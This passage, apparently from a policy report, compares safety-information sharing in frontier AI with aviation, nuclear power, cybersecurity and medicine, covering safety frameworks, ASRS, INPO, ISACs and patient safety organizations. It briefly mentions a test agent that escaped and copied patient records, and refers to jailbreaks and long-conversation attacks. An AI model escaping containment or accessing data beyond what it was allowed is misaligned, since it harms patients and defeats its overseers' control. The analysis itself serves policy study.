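Safety frameworks are the clearest case of a practice that spread. Governments and companies endorsed them in the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, announced at the Seoul summit in May 2024. That November, the Frontier Model Forum's *Components of Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* identified only a handful of firms that had published one. METR later counted twelve such firms.

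A company can keep its safety framework but remove the most demanding part. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its framework and dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that, under the new version, the company would not pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic still had a published framework, so the number of companies with one did not change.

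The six-firm example helps explain why the pledge to pause was more fragile than the promise to test. Testing costs a company about the same whatever its rivals do. A pause costs far more if rivals carry on, because customers move to their newer models. Anthropic could also argue that the public gains little when one careful developer stops and the others don't. That is a reasonable argument against pausing alone, but it also makes one company's pledge to pause weak evidence of what it will do under pressure.

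Other practices need revising because the technology changes. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) warns that an AI agent combined with specialised biology software may have abilities that testers can't easily see when they examine each one separately. A company could follow the 2025 advice on thresholds and still miss the danger by testing only its own model. A good standard therefore needs a review date and someone responsible for the review.

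More than two years after the Seoul summit, AI companies still have no common way to tell whether they have kept their safety commitments. Kumari reports that the companies still do much of the testing internally, under their own frameworks. According to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026), the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI would, among other things, set practical benchmarks for its founders' public safety commitments.

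### A minimum or a ceiling

Critics of industry-written guidance argue that if competitors must all agree, they will settle on whatever the least willing firm accepts. Suppose six firms spend between 10 and 100 hours on elicitation before each release. If the guidance needs everyone's consent and no firm will accept more work than it already does, the guidance will call for 10 hours and no firm's practice will improve. The Forum's decision on elicitation methods fits this pattern, since many experts wanted publication but the lack of consensus prevented it. It doesn't prove the critics right, because some of those who objected may sincerely have feared helping attackers.

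Defenders reply that a written minimum improves practice at the weakest firms. If the six firms agree on 40 hours and the stronger ones don't change what they do, the average rises from about 57 hours to 62. The weakest firm's improvement matters more than the average, because someone who wants help making a pathogen will use whichever model provides it first. But if the stronger firms treat 40 hours as enough and cut back to it, the average falls to 40. Whether a minimum helps therefore depends partly on how the stronger firms respond. Publishing each firm's actual hours would discourage them from cutting back, since customers could see who did more than the guidance required.

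The firm that spends 10 hours also needs a reason to accept 40, which could come from its customers, its insurers or a law. A voluntary body has less influence, especially over companies that don't join. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has rejected industry-wide coordination on safety standards, ETV Bharat reports. 李 reports in *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* that the Standards Authority is not expected to include Meta or many developers of openly released models in its first assessments. An attacker blocked by the members' models could try a model from one of these developers.

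Some in the industry fear the opposite, that the Authority's standards will be demanding enough to keep out competitors, particularly developers of open models. Both fears could come true if a standard requires paperwork that only large companies can afford but too little testing to find the pathogen jailbreak. Drafters could reduce both risks by specifying the result a safeguard must achieve, such as resisting a hidden set of long-conversation attacks, and letting each developer choose how to achieve it.

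## The record in aviation and nuclear power

Frontier AI is too new to show whether shared guidance prevents harm, but airlines and nuclear plant operators have shared safety knowledge for about half a century.

In aviation, the practice grew out of the crash of TWA Flight 514 on 1 December 1974. The plane was descending through cloud towards Dulles Airport, near Washington, when it hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The controller had cleared the crew for the approach when they were 44 miles out, without giving them a minimum altitude. The captain took this as permission to descend at once to 1,800 feet, which was safe only much closer to the runway.

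Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and survived. They told their company about it through a new programme that let pilots report anonymously and without punishment, and United warned its other pilots.

United's warning did leave the airline, contrary to what people often say. According to the accident report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American transport accidents, United also contacted the control tower at Dulles (NTSB, 2022). The tower belonged to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation and runs air traffic control. United came away believing that controllers would clear future flights closer to the airport and watch them on radar when they had time. It then showed the chart to several of its pilots, who all read it correctly, and decided it had nothing to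 recommend to the FAA.

The FAA had also heard about the problem from the Air Force, which questioned its approach procedures in 1967, and from TWA itself, which wrote in 1970 that the unclear clearances could be disastrous. The NTSB listed the FAA's failure to act in time as a contributing cause of the crash.

A sharing platform could have passed United's warning to TWA's pilots, though no platform could have made the FAA rewrite its procedures. About half an hour before the crash, another airline's crew received a similar clearance, asked the controller what altitude was safe, and landed without trouble. A TWA crew that had heard about United's near miss might well have asked the same question.

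### NASA as a neutral host

Witnesses at the NTSB's hearing said that pilots and controllers kept quiet about hazards because they feared punishment. The FAA started a reporting programme in spring 1975, but it could also suspend pilots' licences. According to AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, the FAA recognised that this role would discourage people from trusting the programme, so it asked NASA to receive the reports instead. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) began work in April 1976. NASA's *ASRS Celebrates Its 20th Birthday* (1996) describes an arrangement in which the FAA pays for the system and grants immunity, while NASA sets policy and runs it.

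Anyone can file a report. Each form has a strip with the reporter's name and contact details, which NASA's staff can use to ask questions. They then stamp the strip, return it as a receipt and keep no copy. They also remove anything else from the report that could identify the people involved. If a report describes an urgent hazard, NASA promptly sends the de-identified version to the FAA and others who need it. The FAA may not use the reports to punish anyone, except for information about crimes and accidents, which NASA forwards with names attached.

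The receipt matters if the FAA learns of a mistake some other way. Suppose a pilot strays from her assigned altitude and a controller notices. Under the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), the agency can still record a violation, but it will not fine her or suspend her licence if she proves she reported the event to NASA within ten days of the violation, or of when she should have known about it. The protection doesn't cover deliberate violations, crimes, accidents or cases that show the pilot is unqualified. She also loses it if the FAA has found her in violation in the previous five years.

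The exceptions can be wider than they look. Shackelford's *Proving Inadvertence to Support an ASRP Waiver of Sanction* describes a pilot who had not broken the rules deliberately. The NTSB, which hears such appeals, still agreed that his conduct was not "inadvertent" and denied him the waiver.

Pilots who report to NASA get immunity, a reward that the six firms in the earlier example lacked. A pilot benefits from it even if nobody else files a report. But the FAA can offer immunity only because it can punish pilots, and an American agency that receives a report of a jailbreak usually has no penalty to waive.

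ASRS received about 338,000 reports in its first 20 years. NASA says the system now usually receives more than 10,000 a month, has passed 2.3 million in total, and has never breached a reporter's confidentiality. It is much easier to identify the source of a report among six AI developers than among thousands of pilots.

Few reports lead to an immediate warning. General Aviation News' *More than 100,000 NASA Reports expected to be filed in 2023* (2023) gives a forecast of about 243 alert notices that year, or roughly one for every 400 reports. Researchers can still look for patterns in the rest if staff have time to process them. Linda Connell, who then directed the system, told InvestigateWest some years ago that experts read every report within three days but fully processed only 20%. The system's funding had been flat since 1997 while the number of reports kept rising.

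A rise in reports doesn't mean that flying has become more dangerous or safer. The expected 2023 total was 52% higher than in 2020, when the pandemic had grounded much of the world's air traffic.

Denmark is a clearer test of how changing the rules can affect reporting. Until 2001, Danish air traffic controllers who reported their own mistakes risked punishment and exposure in the press. Parliament then made reporting confidential and promised not to punish controllers for what they reported, except in cases of accidents, deliberate acts, or drug or alcohol use. According to *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004), by the Global Aviation Information Network, the Danish air traffic service received 980 reports in the first year, up from 15 the year before.

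Controllers can't have made 65 times as many mistakes, so they must have been reporting more of them. But the law that promised protection also made reporting compulsory, so the promise may not explain the whole increase. The figures don't show whether Danish flights became safer.

### From pooled data to an agreed measure

Pilots can report only what they notice, but aircraft also record their speed, height and cockpit warnings. In 2007 the FAA and the airlines began to pool such data with voluntary reports in a programme called Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS). SKYbrary's *Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS)* (2025) describes it as a central channel for voluntary exchange between the FAA and American aviation. MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, holds the airlines' data so that neither the regulator nor a competitor can browse one company's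 flights.

Pooling data helps most with rare events. If eight airlines each record three ground-proximity warnings a year near the same hill, each might attribute its three to chance. An analyst who sees all 24 would suspect the approach route.

Somebody then has to decide what to do about the hill. Since 1997 that has been a job for the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST), in which airlines, manufacturers, unions and the FAA work out safety measures together. The structure above it has changed recently. FAA's *Notice of Proposed Order Designating U.S. Aviation Safety Team (USAST)* (2025) describes a new national team that grew out of the ASIAS board and has one chair from industry and one from the FAA. A problem now goes through these steps:

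1. A company or other participant enters the problem in a shared registry.
2. The national team checks that it is real and affects more than one organisation.
3. The team assigns it to a specialist group, such as CAST for airlines.
4. The group assesses the risk and designs a measure, such as new crew training or a change to a procedure.
5. Companies decide for themselves whether to adopt the measure.
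6. The teams track how many have adopted it and whether the risk has fallen.

Frontier developers do much less of the last step. The Frontier Model Forum publishes guidance, but not how many members follow it or what happened when they did. The public may not learn much more about individual airlines, though, because the FAA proposed in August 2025 to keep the submissions confidential, along with information about which companies had adopted a measure. Under the proposal, the agency could still publish combined figures, and confidentiality would not cover reckless conduct or possible crimes.

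### Who deserves credit for the 83%

In 1997 two national commissions recommended cutting the American accident rate by 80% within ten years, according to GAO (2000). CAST adopted a similar goal for the risk of death on commercial flights and reported success. SKYbrary's *CAST Safety Enhancements Plan* says that the fatality rate had fallen 83% by 2007 and credits CAST's safety measures. FAA's *Out Front on Airline Safety* gives the same percentage for 1998 to 2008 but also credits "new aircraft, regulations, and other activities".

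The FAA's version is easier to defend. Flying was getting safer long before CAST existed. Werfelman (2024) reports research that found the risk of dying on a scheduled passenger flight had halved roughly every ten years for five decades. If the American risk had followed that trend, it would have fallen by 50% in a decade. It fell by 83%, to about a third of the level expected from the trend. CAST and other new efforts could explain much of this additional drop. The comparison is rough, because the long trend covers more than the United States and already includes the effects of earlier sharing, such as ASRS.

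Chance also plays a large part when crashes are so rare. The Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST) counts risk in "full planeload equivalents", so an accident that kills half the people on board counts as half a planeload. Its *2000–2022 Fatality Risk Pareto* (2023) records 13.9 planeloads over 23 years, or about 0.6 a year. One crash with no survivors would more than double the average year's total. The commissions were also responding to 1996, when the crashes of two American airliners killed 340 people. Safety would probably have looked better after such a year even if nobody had acted.

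Better equipment was another cause. Flight 514 was a case of "controlled flight into terrain", in which a working aircraft hits the ground because its crew doesn't know how close the ground is. Modern terrain warning systems compare the aircraft's position with a map of the ground and tell the crew to climb. Flight Safety Foundation (2009) reported that no aircraft with a working system of this kind had ever crashed this way.

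But the effects of equipment and sharing can't be separated cleanly. CAST's own list of measures included fitting terrain warning systems, and its analysts used accident data to decide which measures would save the most lives. The crash of Flight 514 also prompted calls for both terrain warnings and confidential reporting (Werfelman, 2024). The evidence suggests that sharing helped the industry choose and spread good equipment and training, which then produced much of the safety gain. Nobody has shown how much of the 83% would have happened without sharing.

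### When the warnings were there

All of these programmes existed when two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. Boeing had added software called MCAS that could push the nose down by itself. It relied on a single sensor, and most pilots had never heard of it.

The first crash had an even closer precursor than Flight 514 did. The day before, the same aircraft had repeatedly pushed its nose down on another flight. An extra pilot who happened to be in the cockpit helped the crew regain control, and they landed safely. Indonesian investigators found that the crew's written report left out important details, including how they had stopped the problem. Mechanics worked on the aircraft overnight without finding the fault, and the next crew took off without knowing how the previous crew had regained control.

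Boeing knew far more about MCAS than any pilot did. A committee of the House of Representatives reported in 2020 that one of Boeing's own test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond to a false MCAS activation in a simulator in 2012 and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing did not tell the FAA. Voluntary reporting by pilots and airlines could not have revealed the result, because only Boeing had the evidence. Frontier AI developers are in the same position with their own test results.

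The committee found that after the first crash, FAA analysts estimated that the MAX could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if Boeing did not fix it. The FAA had already ordered airlines to tell pilots how to respond, and it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. The second crash came about three months after the estimate.

Something similar happened near Washington on 29 January 2025, when an Army helicopter and a passenger jet collided and killed 67 people. According to the NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington*, data had shown repeated close encounters between helicopters and aeroplanes near the airport, but the FAA did not analyse the data enough or act in time. Local controllers had raised concerns, but the agency had not followed their recommendations. Gizmodo's *FAA Could Have Prevented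 Fatal D.C. Plane Collision, Investigation Finds* reports 15,214 close encounters, 85 of them serious, and says that officials reviewed them one at a time.

Those totals should be treated with caution. NTSB's *Safety Data and SMS Presentation* (2026) says that ASIAS supplied the first estimates and that later estimates conflicted with them. It also lists six separate systems that collected reports of such events, including ASRS and an Army database. A helicopter pilot and an airline pilot could therefore report the same encounter to different systems. The Army also took little part in safety reporting and did not monitor its helicopters' flight data.

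The NTSB's *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter* lists the lack of effective data sharing as a contributing factor. But it lists the FAA's placement of the helicopter route, and the agency's failure to review the route or act on recommendations, among the main causes. The board wants the FAA to create a public database of close encounters, with a single definition of a close encounter, where anyone could see a dangerous pattern even if the responsible officials missed it.

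### The nuclear industry's inspectors

The nuclear industry had a warning like United's. In September 1977 a valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators, misled by their instruments, cut back the emergency cooling water. The reactor was running at only 9% of full power, and they corrected the mistake before it did any damage. An engineer at the reactor's manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox, urged colleagues to send new instructions to the other plants that used its reactors, but the company never sent them.

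On 28 March 1979, the same kind of valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, on a reactor from the same manufacturer running at 97% power. The operators again cut back the cooling water, and about half the core melted. The Kemeny Commission, President Carter's commission on the accident, described the missed warning and told the industry to collect and study its operating experience systematically.

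By the end of the year, the companies that ran nuclear plants had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and all of them joined. INPO studies unusual events at each plant and sends warnings to the others. Its inspectors later check whether the plants have followed its advice. INPO's reports on these events were the kind at issue in *Critical Mass*, the disclosure case.

About every two years, an INPO team that includes staff borrowed from other companies' plants spends roughly two weeks at each site. They watch operators at work, read maintenance records and talk to staff at every level. They report to the plant's senior managers, and INPO grades the plant from 1, the best, to 5. Withholding information is harder than in the six-firm example, because the inspectors can find problems that a company has not reported, and sometimes ones that its managers have not noticed.

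In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), his history of INPO, the political scientist Joseph Rees describes how the grades work. They are secret from the public, but INPO's president shows them to the industry's chief executives at a private annual meeting, so an executive with a badly run plant has to face a room full of peers who know it. They care, as the book's title suggests, because after Three Mile Island they believed that one more serious accident at any plant could end the whole industry.

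Insurance premiums add financial pressure. The plants' owners insure much of their property through Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a company they own together. It requires INPO membership and considers the grades when it sets premiums. A company with a poor grade can therefore pay more every year, even if it never has an accident.

INPO cannot fine a company or shut its plant, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can. Rees argues that INPO's private pressure works partly because executives know what the NRC could do if that pressure fails.

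One widely used measure of the results is how often a reactor shuts down automatically when something goes wrong. James Ellis, then INPO's president, told the national commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010 that these shutdowns had fallen from about seven a year at a typical plant in the early 1980s to none.

INPO was not the only cause of this improvement. The NRC imposed many new rules after Three Mile Island, and staff gained experience as new plants aged. Companies also had a strong commercial reason to avoid shutdowns, because an idle reactor earns nothing. Moreover, a plant can run for months without a shutdown while a much more serious problem develops.

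### Peach Bottom and Davis-Besse

INPO's best-known success was at Peach Bottom, a plant in Pennsylvania owned by the Philadelphia Electric Company. On 31 March 1987, the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. INPO had criticised its management for years, and the company had made promises but changed little.

The company then wrote a recovery plan, which INPO considered inadequate because it left the same management culture in place. In January 1988 INPO's president, Zack Pate, sent a harsh account of the managers' failures directly to the board of directors. The company's two most senior executives left soon afterwards, and the plant reopened in 1989 under new leadership.

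Peer pressure worked here, but only after the regulator had closed the plant. INPO had known about the poor management for years and could not force the company to fix it. The directors had to listen once the closure was costing the company money every day.

The failure happened at Davis-Besse, the plant where the missed warning of 1977 had occurred. In March 2002, workers found that acid from a years-long leak of cooling water had eaten a cavity about the size of a football into the lid of the reactor vessel. Only a steel lining less than a centimetre thick was holding back the reactor's pressure at that spot.

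The NRC had written to plants about the danger of this kind of acid corrosion in 1988. In 2001, after inspectors found cracks at a plant in South Carolina, it asked operators of similar reactors to check theirs for cracks. NRC staff drafted an order to shut Davis-Besse by the end of that year, but the agency let the plant run until mid-February. The NRC's inspector general later found that the agency had done so largely to spare the company the cost of an early shutdown. INPO's regular inspections also missed the damage.

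Davis-Besse's managers had received the warnings and had seen rust and acid deposits around the lid. They put off a proper cleaning and inspection to avoid keeping the reactor idle for longer. Sharing more information with them would probably not have helped. An inspector who insisted on seeing the lid, or a regulator willing to accept the cost of closing the plant, could have helped.

### Which of these conditions AI has

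Aviation and nuclear power had four advantages that made sharing work better. Frontier AI has only some of them:

| Condition | In aviation and nuclear power | In frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| A regulator that can stop operations | The FAA can ground aircraft and the NRC can close plants | Partial: the EU can fine developers, but the United States has no comparable licensing system |
| Common technology | Many companies run the same aircraft or similar reactors | Largely present: the same jailbreak often works on several models |
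| Visible accidents | A crash or meltdown is hard to hide, and public investigators examine it | Partial: an agent's break-in may come to light, but misuse of a jailbreak may not |
| Shared reputation | One accident can frighten customers away from every company | Partial: a disaster could bring new laws for all, but customers can also switch to a rival |

AI most resembles aviation and nuclear power in having common technology, but lessons about that technology go out of date sooner. An airline can use a lesson about a particular aircraft for decades, whereas AI developers replace their models within months. A warning about one model therefore has to spread quickly or describe a weakness that later models are likely to share.

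The industries also differ in how companies compete. When INPO began, most American electricity companies served their own territories and did not compete for customers, so a company lost little by helping another run its reactor well. Airlines compete but still share safety data, though passengers rarely choose an airline by its maintenance record. AI developers compete on safety, so they are less likely than power companies to let a rival's engineers spend two weeks reading their test logs.

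Independent evaluators could do that job instead, if developers keep the promises of access that several made in autumn 2026. They would be most like INPO's inspectors if they could compare companies and show the results to all the chief executives. Even then, a poor grade would put limited pressure on a company without an insurer that charged more for it or a regulator that could act on it. The United States showed in 2026 that it can make a developer suspend access to a model, but companies can't easily predict when it will do so again. INPO's members, by contrast, knew which agency could close their plants and roughly what would lead it to act.

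The lack of a public accident investigator may matter as much as the lack of a regulator. The NTSB could question witnesses and read company and government records, which is how it learned that United had called the tower at Dulles and that the FAA had ignored earlier complaints. It could do the same for the helicopter route 50 years later. No comparable American body has standing authority to investigate AI accidents. If a developer warned its rivals through the Frontier Model Forum and one of them ignored the warning, the public might never find out.

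## The record in cybersecurity and medicine

Governments have also spent decades promoting sharing platforms in cybersecurity and medicine. Inspectors have examined several of them and found that many intended participants left, never joined, or received little they could use.

### How the ISACs began

In May 1998 President Clinton signed a directive on attacks against essential services such as banking, power and telephones. Private companies owned most of these services, so the government needed their help to learn about attacks. The directive told officials to encourage the companies to create an information sharing and analysis center (ISAC), and it let the companies decide the design. The center would collect reports, remove sensitive details, and pass warnings to companies and a new FBI warning center. It would have no regulatory or law-enforcement role.

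The directive described a single center, but industries built their own. Financial companies started one in 1999. According to NSTAC, a committee that advised the president on telecommunications, an existing coordination center became the telephone industry's ISAC in early 2000. The proposed AI-ISAC might fill a gap between industries that dates from this period.

The directive also ordered a study of liability and other legal obstacles to sharing. Congress passed the main legal protection 17 years later, in the 2015 Act.

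### What banks get for their fees

The financial industry's centre, FS-ISAC, is usually considered one of the strongest. FS-ISAC's *Operating Rules* allow four kinds of participant: financial firms and their trade associations, vendors of security products, companies that run security for financial firms, and small American banks and credit unions that receive only critical warnings. The rules bar regulators from the centre's channels, so a bank can describe a break-in without its supervisor listening. The exception is authorised regulatory staff who need the information for purposes such as protecting their own agency's systems.

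FS-ISAC sets each firm's annual dues according to its exposure to cyber risk, which it judges by criteria such as assets, revenue and clearing customers. Under the published prices of Health-ISAC, the health industry's centre, an organisation with revenue below $100 million pays $2,400 a year and one with revenue of $10–15 billion pays $30,000 for the same benefits. The higher dues from large members help small members afford to join.

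The fees pay for analysts who turn members' reports into warnings and briefings. Members also have a secure chat system, where a security engineer who sees a strange login can ask whether other banks have seen it. In exercises, banks rehearse their response to an attack and find gaps that none would have noticed alone.

In a series of exercises with the government, participants realised that an attack could destroy a bank's records and leave its customers unable to reach their money. In response, the industry set up Sheltered Harbor in 2015, a scheme in which banks back up customers' account data every night in a standard format. If a bank's systems fail, it can use the protected copy to restore basic services. The exercises clearly produced a safeguard, but it is much harder to show how many losses FS-ISAC has prevented.

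Banks keep paying for FS-ISAC, which suggests they find it useful. But American bank regulators recommended in 2014 that institutions of all sizes join, so some may pay mainly to satisfy their supervisors.

### The rise and fall of Automated Indicator Sharing

The Department of Homeland Security started the 2015 Act's free federal programme, Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS), in 2016. A participant's computer sends in an indicator, such as an internet address that attackers use to control infected machines. The system checks the indicator for personal information and forwards it to other participants, whose computers can block the address automatically.

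DHS OIG's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025), a report by the department's inspector general, gives these figures:

| Year | Federal participants | Other participants | Indicators and defensive measures shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 33 | 155 | 1.7 million |
| 2018 | 33 | 219 | 4.4 million |
| 2019 | 45 | 223 | 4.6 million |
| 2020 | 52 | 252 | 12.0 million |
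| 2021 | 21 | 129 | 9.9 million |
| 2022 | 18 | 117 | 0.8 million |
| 2023 | 17 | 71 | 1.1 million |
| 2024 | 18 | 87 | 10.3 million |

A 2024 inspector general report examined the fall. Between 2020 and 2022, the total number of participants dropped from 304 to 135 and sharing dropped by 93%, according to The Record's *CISA pledges to resolve issues with threat sharing system after watchdog report*.

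The two declines happened mostly at different times. Half of the participants left in 2021, but the number of indicators fell by only 18% that year, so those who left probably hadn't contributed much. In 2022 few participants left, but the number of indicators fell by 92%.

A single federal agency, which the inspector general did not name, caused most of the 2022 fall. It had shared about nine million indicators and stopped because of unspecified security concerns about moving information from its own system into AIS. FedScoop's *CISA's outreach issues hinder threat-sharing service, watchdog says* reports that the collection open to federal agencies shrank from 9,484,158 indicators in 2021 to 413,834 in 2022. That drop accounts for nearly all of the programme's loss that year. It works out to about 96%, although the inspector general's 2025 report gives 99%.

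The 2024 report blamed the loss of participants partly on CISA, which had no strategy for recruiting and keeping organisations that supply data. In March 2022, CISA finished a major upgrade that let participants filter indicators and submit them anonymously. Two months later, it stopped promoting the programme without explanation. It also abandoned a plan to advertise AIS in an online marketplace. At least one major organisation learned that AIS existed only through its own research. The pause in promotion came after the departures of 2021, so it can't explain them, but it would have made those participants harder to replace.

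### Ten million indicators

The recovery in 2024 also depended on one participant, a private cybersecurity platform that joined in March and supplied 89% of the indicators in the public collection and 83% of those in the federal one. Without its contributions, the total would have been about 1.5 million instead of 10.3 million.

Even the total may be misleading, because it adds the collections together and the platform put more than four million indicators into each of the two main ones. If these were largely the same indicators, the total counts them twice. But the platform passes on data from its own customers, so its contributions may come from many organisations.

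A large number of indicators can still be of little use. Defense One (2022) reports that the inspector general reviewed 2019 and 2020, when AIS grew to its peak, and found that most indicators lacked the context people needed to act on them. For example, an engineer who receives only an internet address doesn't know when attackers used it or for what. If its owner has since rented it to an honest supplier, blocking it could stop a hospital's orders.

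Some agencies still had this problem years later. IC OIG's *Interagency Joint Report on Compliance with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act* (2025) combines the findings of several inspectors general for 2023 and 2024. The Commerce Department said that many AIS indicators lacked enough information to show whether they were still relevant, and it didn't count how many it received. The Treasury's security operations centre chose to get indicators through a commercial service instead of AIS, and said that information from CISA arrived weeks or months after the attackers had been active. The Treasury, which now houses Gold Eagle, has therefore experienced a slow clearinghouse as a recipient.

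The same joint report concludes that sharing improved and was generally timely and adequate. For Homeland Security, that conclusion is based on a small test in which DHS OIG reviewed 17 unclassified indicators from each year and found no problems. Even if DHS OIG had picked the 17 from 2024 at random, that result would be consistent with about one in six of that year's indicators being late or inadequate.

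It is also unclear what recipients did with the indicators. The inspector general asked 135 participants for their views and heard from only 10, all private organisations. Those it interviewed called AIS useful, but participants who liked the service may have been more willing to talk about it.

AIS costs about $1 million a month to run, or roughly $114,000 a year for each of the 105 participants in 2024. That could be cheap if the programme stopped one attack on a power company, but CISA had no figures showing whether it did. The inspector general recommended that CISA compare the programme's costs and benefits. CISA expected to finish by the end of June 2026, but it is unclear whether it has.

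### When the government is the host or the funder

CISA set up the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) in 2021 so that its staff could plan joint responses to attacks with companies and other agencies. Machines can't do this planning, though they can exchange addresses quickly. In 2024 the JCDC ran two exercises on AI security incidents, which helped CISA write its AI playbook.

In June 2024 a committee that advises CISA called for changes to a key partnership with industry. The Record's report on this didn't name the partnership, but it was almost certainly the JCDC. Participants had told Politico that the partnership was "hampered by mismanagement", acted slowly on tips and had too few technical experts. They spoke anonymously, and outsiders can't check how common their experience was. But a company that sends a tip and hears nothing for weeks has little reason to send another. CISA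 has since cut staff, which can't have made it easier for the agency to respond to tips.

The MS-ISAC, the centre for state and local governments, began charging for membership after it lost its federal funding. The non-profit Center for Internet Security runs the centre, which for about two decades used federal money to offer free warnings and help to states, cities, schools and tribal governments. CISA cut part of that funding in March 2025 and ended the rest on 30 September, the day the 2015 Act first expired.

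A large state can probably afford the fee, but a small town with one computer technician may drop out. The town then stops getting warnings and stops sending reports to the centre. If a criminal group tries a new attack on small towns first, large states will hear about it later than they would have if the towns were still reporting.

An advantage of paid membership is that members who pay can complain or leave if the service is poor. But a town deciding whether to join doesn't take account of the warnings that other governments would get from its reports, so there is a good case for subsidising small members. To protect that subsidy, a platform could draw on several sources of funding, with large members covering most of the running costs, as they do at Health-ISAC, and public money paying for small members.

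### A legal privilege for hospitals

In medicine, Congress tried to remove the fear of lawsuits with the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005. The act created patient safety organizations (PSOs), outside bodies that collect reports of mistakes and near misses from hospitals and advise on how to prevent them. The Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), part of the health department, decides which bodies qualify.

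Suppose a nurse nearly gives a patient ten times the correct dose because two drug labels look alike. She reports it within the hospital, and the hospital sends the report to its patient safety organization (PSO). The PSO finds similar reports from other hospitals and recommends storing the drugs apart. It can also send the report, with names removed, to a national database, where researchers can look for patterns across the country.

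The law calls the protected material "patient safety work product". With narrow exceptions, nobody can obtain it through a lawsuit or use it as evidence, and a person who reveals it improperly can be fined. The privilege does not cover the patient's medical record, so an injured patient can still use that record to show what happened. It also excludes information the hospital collects or keeps separately from its system for reporting to a PSO.

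The last exclusion led to disputes, because many states require hospitals to keep incident reports or send them to regulators. A hospital might prepare one document for both purposes and then claim that the federal privilege covers it.

In *Tibbs v. Bunnell* (2014), the family of a woman who had died after back surgery wanted the hospital's incident report. The Kentucky Supreme Court held that the privilege did not protect information that state law required the hospital to record in such a report. Two years later, in *Baptist Health Richmond v. Clouse*, the court gave hospitals more protection. A hospital that had met its reporting duties could keep its safety material private, but if it hadn't, a judge could review the material and release the information the state required.

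Florida's Supreme Court went further in *Charles v. Southern Baptist Hospital of Florida* (2017). The state's constitution gives patients a right to see records of medical mistakes. The court held that the hospital couldn't withhold records required by state law from patients by placing them in its PSO system.

Not every court has read the privilege narrowly. In 2012 an Illinois appeals court refused to make the pharmacy chain Walgreens hand over medication error reports it had prepared for its PSO. In 2016 guidance, the federal health department advised hospitals to keep records they needed for outside obligations separate from material for their PSO.

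The courts were reasonably concerned that a law meant to encourage learning would weaken the laws that hold hospitals to account if a hospital could hide a required report by sending a copy to its PSO. But separating the two kinds of record takes work, and staff often have to decide where a report belongs before they know how serious the event was. The AI company whose escaped test agent turned out to have copied patient records would face the same difficulty under a similar privilege. Legislators could reduce this difficulty by protecting the analysis and discussion of an event while leaving the basic facts open to regulators and courts.

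### Hospitals that joined but could not pool their data

*Patient Safety Organizations*, a 2019 report from the health department's inspector general, gives a mixed assessment. It reports that over half of general acute-care hospitals worked with a patient safety organization (PSO) and that nearly all of those hospitals found it valuable. PSOs did much better than AIS, even though courts had already narrowed the hospitals' legal protection.

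The national database did worse. It only works if hospitals describe events in the same way, so AHRQ wrote standard forms called the Common Formats. In 2019, 31 of the 74 PSOs could not contribute because they didn't use these forms, according to HHS OIG. One hospital might record the drug mix-up as a "labelling problem" and another as a "dosing error". A PSO analyst who knows both hospitals can tell that these mean the same thing, but they may be counted separately in the national database. Changing forms takes each PSO time and money, while the benefits go mostly to hospitals elsewhere.

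HHS OIG's *The Patient Safety Organization Program* found that in 2025 uncertainty about legal protection still made some hospitals reluctant to share data for national learning. It also criticised the programme for rarely involving patients and families, who may notice mistakes that staff miss.

Many mistakes never reach a PSO because the hospital's own reporting system doesn't record them. An earlier review by the inspector general found that 27% of hospitalised patients on Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for older people, suffered some harm from their care. Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems* reports that incident reporting systems missed about half of such events, and that hospitals investigated even fewer. The number of reports is therefore a poor measure of safety, as it is in aviation.

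### England's millions of reports

England went further in collecting reports nationally. Its National Reporting and Learning System (NRLS) began in 2003 and by the mid-2010s was receiving about 1.5 million reports a year from across the National Health Service. Reading them all at ten minutes each would have required about 150 full-time staff, not counting the staff needed to investigate the events.

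Clinical staff concentrated on reports of death and severe harm, and the system produced some national safety alerts. But most reports described routine events, and few came from doctors. Another report of a patient falling out of bed adds little when a hospital has already received 1,000 of them. A report that a feeding tube fits a connector meant for a vein could save lives, but it is easy to miss among so many others.

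In *The problem with incident reporting* (2016), Macrae argued that healthcare had spent 15 years building forms, categories and databases while neglecting what happens after somebody files a report. Macrae summed up the result as "we collect too much and do too little". Learning depends on people who investigate why an event happened and change how others work. Adding reports without adding investigators can make a system worse, because the same staff have more to sort.

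Pooling many reports can reveal rare dangers, as it does in aviation, so a platform need not limit itself to a few. It can ask for brief records of common events and detailed accounts of unusual ones. For example, it could count falls automatically and send an investigator to look into the feeding tube incident.

England has since changed both the database and the rules for investigation. The Learn from Patient Safety Events service began in 2021, and the NHS shut down the old system in June 2024. The new service can also record examples of good care and is meant to make reports easier to analyse. But it still collects reports, so replacing the database does not by itself address Macrae's criticism.

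In 2022 the NHS introduced the Patient Safety Incident Response Framework, under which hospitals decide how to respond to an event mainly by how much they can learn from it. Previously, severe harm usually led to a formal investigation, even when the hospital already understood the cause. Hospitals can now spend that time investigating a near miss whose cause is unknown.

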